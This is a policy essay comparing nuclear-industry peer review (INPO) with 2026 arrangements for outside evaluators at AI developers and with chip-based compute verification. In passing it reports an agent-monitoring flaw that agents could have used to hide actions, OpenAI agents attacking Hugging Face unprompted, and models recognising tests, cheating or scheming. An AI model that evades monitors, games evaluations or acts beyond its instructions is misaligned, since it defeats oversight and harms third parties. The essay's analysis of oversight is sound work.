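In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that obeying government regulations did not guarantee safety, and that the industry also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in StoneTurn's review of American nuclear regulation. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since.

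These companies worried that one careless utility could ruin the rest, but they did not suspect each other of plotting anything. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill thought the utilities had created INPO out of self-interest, and pointed out that an industry's survival may depend on its worst members. The utilities may also have had a financial motive. The blogger Devanney argues that the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of compensating the victims of a large accident, had turned the utilities into one another's insurers.

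INPO reviews each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, some of them on loan from other utilities. The teams watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observe refuelling and start-ups. They also examine maintenance, training and management, and compare what they see with standards that are often higher than the legal minimum. In 2006, INPO carried out 33 of these reviews, and utilities lent it more than 600 employees for short assignments. The borrowed reviewers' own plants are also reviewed by employees of other utilities.

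The ratings came a few years after the first reviews. In 1983 INPO gave each chief executive a set of indicators for his own plants, including an overall judgement of performance. INPO's board then approved a private assessment after every review, which eventually became a number from 1 to 5. A 1 means excellent, and a 5 means the margin of safety is substantially reduced. Plants rated 3 or 4 might have widespread equipment problems, leaders who set low standards, or staff with gaps in basic knowledge. By 2007 no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. The review team tells the utility's chief executive the result in person, and the next team checks whether the utility has made the improvements it promised.

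INPO and its members keep the reports confidential. A member may not pass them to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage, and it must keep them out of lawsuits if it can. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by the federal auditor GAO, gives INPO's reasons. INPO thought that staff would be less candid if they expected the public to read what they said, and that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim to meet the rules instead of exceeding them.

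The reports do go to one outsider, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities sponsor. It reviews them for anything that might affect whether it can insure a plant. The results also affect what members pay for insurance, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the utility's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend its membership. As of 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Suspension would have made it hard for a utility to get insurance, and therefore to keep running its plants.

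INPO has no legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issues licences, inspects plants and fines companies that break the rules. If INPO learns of a violation that a utility is legally required to report but has not, it must make sure the NRC is told. NRC inspectors read INPO's reviews at each plant, but under the rules GAO described, they could not take copies away or use the reviews as grounds for regulatory action.

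GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections in 1991. But in 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to about five, because INPO was doing similar and more thorough work. GAO also found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The utilities knew about those problems, but the public might not have, since INPO's warnings were private. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices regardless.

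### How much did the reviews achieve?

The industry's record improved greatly. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and radiation doses and industrial accidents were a seventh of their earlier level. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of INPO, also treats the industry's self-regulation as a success.

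The reviews still missed problems. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have serious damage to its reactor vessel lid, even though INPO teams had been visiting American plants for about twenty years and the NRC had its own inspectors. INPO blamed failings in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry. Afterwards every American plant had to implement INPO's recommendations, and review teams checked that it had.

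The utilities also competed much less than AI developers do. When INPO began, most American utilities were local monopolies, so a utility that cut its spending on safety could not use the savings to take its neighbour's customers. In the running example, required trust falls from 57 per cent to 14 per cent when the value of the lead drops from 3 to zero. INPO says that its members have kept sharing safety information even though some of them now compete, which is encouraging. But they had cooperated for years before that competition began, and a region's electricity market is a smaller prize than the one AI developers are pursuing.

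Each utility may have had a strong reason to prevent a meltdown whatever the others did, in which case they were not in an assurance game. A meltdown hurts the plant's owner most, and each careless plant added its own share to the total risk. Safe operation also seems to have been profitable, since a plant that runs at 91 per cent of its capacity sells over 40 per cent more electricity than one that runs at 63 per cent. If so, INPO's reviews may have worked largely by teaching utilities how to run their plants better and by embarrassing the executives of the worst ones. Their success would then be weaker evidence that peer review can end a deadlock caused by distrust.

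### Would trust have grown anyway?

Suppose trust between rivals rises and falls for reasons that have nothing to do with inspection. Half of all pairs gain 4 percentage points a year and half lose 4, and a pair signs a verification agreement when its trust climbs past 36 per cent. Only pairs whose trust is rising will sign. Five years after signing, their average trust will be 56 per cent, while trust among the other pairs will have fallen by 20 points. The agreements will look like a great success even if no inspections took place.

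The five cases can be set against this possibility by looking at what had changed before regular checks began.

| Case | What changed first | Regular checks | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Gorbachev accepted inspection in 1987 | 1988–2001 | Trust among inspectors, then a dispute from at least 2013 |
| Argentina and Brazil | Nuclear cooperation from 1980 | ABACC, created in 1991 | Continued cooperation |
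| Biological weapons | The United States ended its programme in 1969 | None | Secret Soviet expansion |
| Iraq | Defeat in war in 1991 | 1991–98 | Continued suspicion and an invasion |
| Nuclear utilities | The accident of 1979 | From about 1981 | Better safety and reliability |

Argentina and Brazil fit the sceptical story well. Nuclear Engineering International lists scholars' explanations for why neither country built a bomb, including the return to democracy, economic liberalisation, the psychology of the leaders and confidence-building measures. It dates the start of the nuclear rapprochement to the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the two countries were on the same side in treaty negotiations and both disliked the international non-proliferation rules. The Soviet acceptance of inspection also looks more like a result of Gorbachev's new policies than a cause of them.

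Even if better relations explain why these agreements began, inspection may help to explain why they lasted. Jervis worried that leaders cannot bind their successors. Sarney and Alfonsín had both left office before ABACC existed, and the agency has outlasted the presidencies of Menem and Collor too. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but the INF inspections continued for another ten years with its successor states. Weekly inspections give a new government a reason to trust its neighbour that does not depend on a good personal relationship between their presidents. These cases don't prove that inspection made the agreements last, since relations might have stayed good without it. But improved relations explain the start of an agreement more convincingly than its survival through a change of government.

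The case of Iraq has the opposite selection bias. Inspectors are usually forced on the countries that others trust least, so comparing Iraq with Argentina would make inspection by consent look better than it is and forced inspection look worse.

INPO avoids part of the difficulty because the whole industry joined, not just the utilities that already got on well. But Three Mile Island frightened the utilities, their insurers and the regulator at the same time, and any of them might have improved safety without peer reviews. To measure what the reviews added, one would need utilities that experienced the same accident under the same regulator but stayed out of INPO, and no American utility stayed out.

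## Can AI developers verify each other's safety investment?

An agreement between AI developers to check each other's safety work has to specify what the inspectors will examine, because the developers have no standards as settled as the written ones that INPO's reviewers apply to nuclear plants. Inspectors could examine inputs (the computing power, staff and time a developer devotes to safety), procedures (whether it ran the tests and maintained the safeguards it promised), or results (how its models behave).

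### Inputs

A developer's spending on safety shows up in its payroll, its budget and its logs of which team used which computers. An inspector who could see these records would probably notice within weeks if the developer halved its safety staff. To hide a cut that large, the developer would have to falsify records that its engineers and accountants use every day.

A developer could easily overstate its safety investment by relabelling product work as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more profitable, so a developer could move a product team into the safety budget without changing what anyone does.

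Even an honest pledge can be hard to check. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed a pledge to use at least 20 per cent of the company's computing power for safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, had said that OpenAI was not keeping it. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* adds that the company had originally promised the 20 per cent to one group, whose leaders had since left. Even with perfect logs, an inspector could not have determined whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge without knowing which work counted. The inspector would also need to know what total the percentage refers to. If a developer promises a fifth of the computers it owns today and doubles its stock every year, after two years the promise covers only 5 per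 cent of them.

False alarms are likely too, because safety spending can fall when a developer reorganises its teams or finds a cheaper method.

Even with accurate accounts, a rival would not know whether the safety spending worked. Suppose developer A is certain that B spends the promised 1 unit on safety, but thinks B's work has only an even chance of preventing harm. If A invests, it gets 10 if B's work succeeds and 3 if it fails, for an average of 6.5. If A skimps, it gets 7 either way because its own unsafe system does the damage, so it skimps. To invest, A would have to be 4/7 confident in B's work, the same confidence it needed in B's intentions when there were no checks.

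### Procedures

A developer that skips a promised test leaves a gap in its records, which an inspector on site could find in days. A weak test is harder to detect, because an inspector who checks only whether outsiders tested a model won't learn whether they had enough time. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses what models can do in biology, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release, but it got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

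Safeguards can also be in place but not work. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes. Someone who only confirmed that the monitor was running would have missed the problem. But even a developer that spends heavily on monitoring will have flaws in its software, so a rival would be wrong to treat each one as a breach.

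Inspectors may also have more to read than they can manage. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Three outside researchers spent six days on site investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one researcher described those agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here, because access raises the detection probability only if the inspectors have time to use it.

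### Results

A rival ultimately cares whether the models are dangerous. Inspectors can set a model tasks and read records of what it did in use, but its behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Some models recognise tests and may behave better during them, and models also cheat. METR (2026) reports that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (via KPBS) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. He also thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models were not cheating in pursuit of long-term goals, so tests can still be informative.

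Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming. It wants outsiders to examine the later stages of training, including intermediate versions of the model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. This would assess the developer's procedures as well as the model's test results, since a developer that trained away a warning sign without investigating it might produce a model that passed every test.

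Public accidents are another result that everyone can see. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. Such incidents are some evidence of skimping on safety, but Dario Amodei acknowledges that similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

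Suppose a developer that invests in safety has a 30 per cent chance of a public accident each year, and one that skimps has a 60 per cent chance. An accident then halves the odds that the developer was investing. A rival that was 60 per cent confident that the developer was investing should now be 43 per cent confident. In the original game, this drop is enough to make the rival skimp, even though the developer may have done all the work it promised.

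The three kinds of check compare roughly as follows.

| Inspectors check | Chance of catching a breach | Detection lag | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | High for large cuts, low for relabelled work | Weeks | Reorganisations, cheaper methods |
| Procedures | High for skipped tests, low for weak ones | Days on site, otherwise months | Missing records, ordinary bugs |
| Results | Low if models behave well in tests | Months, or until an accident | Accidents at careful developers |

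Developers could use all three checks, but they would have to decide how much evidence to require before acting. Suppose that over a year the checks catch 30, 40 and 20 per cent of breaches, that each wrongly flags an honest developer 5 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Breaches caught | Honest developers accused | Required trust, assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
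| Act on any alarm | 66% | 14% | 39% |
| Act only if two checks agree | 21% | 0.7% | 49% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, only the first rule sustains cooperation. The second waits for confirmation, and with checks this weak, it misses too many breaches.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

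He proposed this as the first of three steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. In the third, governments would seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. He called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and Anthropic took that step without waiting for its rivals. Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

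On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The one-page accord is voluntary. It calls on each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess both, and have a board committee oversee everything.

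The accord's checks are much weaker than its pledges. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company's outside auditors report to its own board committee, not to the other signatories. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually settle what counts as safety work.

### What the evaluators got

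Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports.

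On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working in its offices. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models and their risks. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The details come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

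| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for feasibility, security or intellectual property |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others |
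| Publication | No veto, but narrowly defined redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |
| Disputed redactions | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

The detail about Anthropic's employees comes from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Under OpenAI's other agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but Mother Jones notes that OpenAI admitted this is less than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

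Anthropic does not offer every evaluator the same terms as METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company made them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Until OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak was its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

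Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable.

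A rival trying to judge OpenAI can learn more from the terms it gives outside evaluators than from Altman's promise in September. Any developer can make a promise, but one that skimps on safety has more reason to avoid giving outsiders real access. By that measure, Anthropic's terms for METR should reassure a rival more than OpenAI's terms for Apollo. But a developer willing to invest in safety would also restrict access if it had valuable secrets. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* in December that neither company was giving evaluators everything that "employee-like" implies, and attributed this to intellectual property. OpenAI's restrictions are therefore at most weak evidence that it is skimping on safety.

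### Do rivals find out in time to respond?

The 2026 arrangements were not designed to warn rivals of a breach. Evaluators report to the developer they are assessing and, after redactions, to the public. Under the terms announced so far, rivals receive only the public information.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and explained how they monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public report covering all of them. It designed the exercise to be repeated, which would let rivals compare each other over time. But each developer decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so a developer could have kept the worst findings about itself out of the public report.

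Publication also takes time. METR and Redwood finished their work on OpenAI's monitoring system on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 22 October, more than ten weeks later. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary.

Delaying a report by a few weeks can make a check useless. Suppose assessors spend four months at a developer, notice 60 per cent of breaches, and publish one month after they finish. A breach is equally likely at any point in the four months, and gives the developer a decisive lead three months later. The report then appears in time only for breaches in the last two months, which are half of the total, so the probability of detecting a breach in time is 30 per cent. If redactions delay the report by another month, the probability falls to 15 per cent, below the 25 per cent needed for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma variant. Assessors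 could avoid the delay by sending rivals a short notice as soon as they confirm a breach.

The companies also have not said what would happen if a rival's evaluators found a breach. Anthropic's policy makes some of its commitments depend on what other developers do. An evaluator's report could supply the missing evidence of what they are doing, but someone would still have to decide whether that evidence was good enough.

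A bad report could hurt a developer even if its rivals didn't respond. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. If a developer that skimped lost staff and customers worth between 2 and 4 units, that loss alone would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma variant into an assurance game. The evaluators would then act more like a regulator that imposes a fine than like the inspectors in a verification agreement.

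### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

A rival will discount a report if it thinks the evaluator was afraid to offend the developer being evaluated. If evaluators notice half of all breaches but leave half of those out of their report to protect the relationship, the detection probability falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the minimum for the Prisoner's Dilemma variant.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published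 a letter saying that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI products to businesses, so it appears to fail the letter's first condition.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has disclosed that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with company staff. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire has links to two competing developers. OpenAI considered buying it for more than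 $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to The Information as cited by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

Some overlap between evaluators and the companies they assess is hard to avoid, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations and their staff need experience of those companies. One remedy is to let each developer help choose the other's inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the Americans who watched the gate at Votkinsk worked for the American government, so it did not have to worry that Moscow was paying them. An AI company would not let a rival's employees into its laboratories, but it might accept an evaluator approved by both sides and paid from a common fund.

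### Trade secrets and competition law

Both companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators partly because they may work for other firms. METR also keeps its embedded team's findings from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

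These information barriers protect secrets, but they make it harder to compare developers. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to apply the same standard to both and tell each, with a yes or no, whether the other was keeping its promises. Both companies would have to agree to this.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an intermediary, as VentureBeat reported. Those tests covered the models' behaviour, which customers can already observe, so they put fewer secrets at risk than an inspection of budgets or training would.

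The law may be a bigger obstacle to acting on the findings than to sharing them. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the obvious difficulty. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between rivals to release products more slowly closely resembles a promise to restrict output. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on price competition among its members, rejecting the society's argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

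An agreement to run certain safety tests and have an outsider confirm them is probably easier to defend legally, because competitors often set safety standards together. The legal risk grows if the developers exchange release dates or research plans, or agree to delay products when a test goes badly. A yes-or-no report from an independent evaluator therefore has a legal advantage as well. To agree on limits to the pace of development, the developers would probably need an exemption or a law that imposed the limits on everyone.

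### When the law requires an audit

At the end of September, KPBS reported that no law required outside evaluation of AI models and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended it for large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois's SB 315 is one such mandate. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies could let AI improve itself.

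A mandate would strengthen the evaluators and also remove the decision about whether to sign. The intrusive inspection scheme described earlier requires 59 per cent trust when developers can refuse it. If the law imposes the inspection on both developers, each bears the cost of 3 whether it invests or skimps, so the cost no longer affects that choice. Required trust then falls to 19 per cent, even without a legal penalty for skimping.

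The value of an audit requirement depends on what auditors have to check. Mowshowitz suspects that a required risk report would be easy to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own. A national law also gives developers no assurance about rivals abroad.

### Checks between states

Rival governments are unlikely to let each other's inspectors work inside their AI laboratories. They can more easily check each other's computing power. Training a leading model takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. These chips run in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are visible to satellites. Counting chips can't show whether anyone has tested a model for safety, so it is better suited to verifying an agreement to pause training or limit its scale.

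An imperfect count of chips can be good enough. Suppose a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 98 per cent of them. The missing 20,000 could be in a secret data centre. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips three months, it would take the hidden chips 15 months, which leaves time to find them. But if better methods halved the computing power needed, it would take them only seven and a half months.

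Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of every large training run, and inspectors would check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records. Large runs are hard to hide from this method because they use so many chips. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre had worked on a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

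Chips could go further and enforce the rules themselves. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple propose this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would have a second processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that monitors how the chip is used. The design would be public so that every country could inspect it, and the rules could be updated. A companion paper by Aarne and Petrie compares two kinds of agreement. In one, the processor only produces evidence that a country is complying, and other countries decide how to respond. In the other, the chip blocks any use that breaks the agreed rules.

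In the running example, suppose the rule is one that a chip can enforce, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and skimping means breaking it. If other countries detect 90 per cent of breaches in time, required trust is 19 per cent in the assurance game and 20 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma variant. Suppose instead that the chips block 90 per cent of attempts, so that a country that tries to skimp usually ends up investing. In the assurance game, investing is then the better choice even against a rival that is certain to try to skimp. This holds whenever the chips block more than 4/7 of attempts, so a country needs the same 57 per cent confidence as before, but in the hardware rather than in its rival. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, both countries would still try to skimp, because a blocked attempt leaves a country no worse off than investing. But most attempts would fail,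 and each country would get 9.2 on average instead of 4.

Some of these methods already exist, though not as part of any treaty on AI.

| Method | Status |
|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | In use by governments and independent researchers |
| Chip sales and export records | In use, but smuggling leaves gaps |
| Chips that prove what software they are running | On sale to protect customers' data |
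| Snapshots checked against training records | Proposal, with some small-scale research |
| Chips that enforce agreed rules | Proposal |

Enforcement by hardware would also give countries new reasons for distrust. Each country would have to trust that the chips had no hidden flaw that let its rival escape the rules, and that whoever could update the rules would not use that power to shut down its computers. Chips already in use lack the second processor, so the countries would need to count and monitor them by older methods until they wore out.
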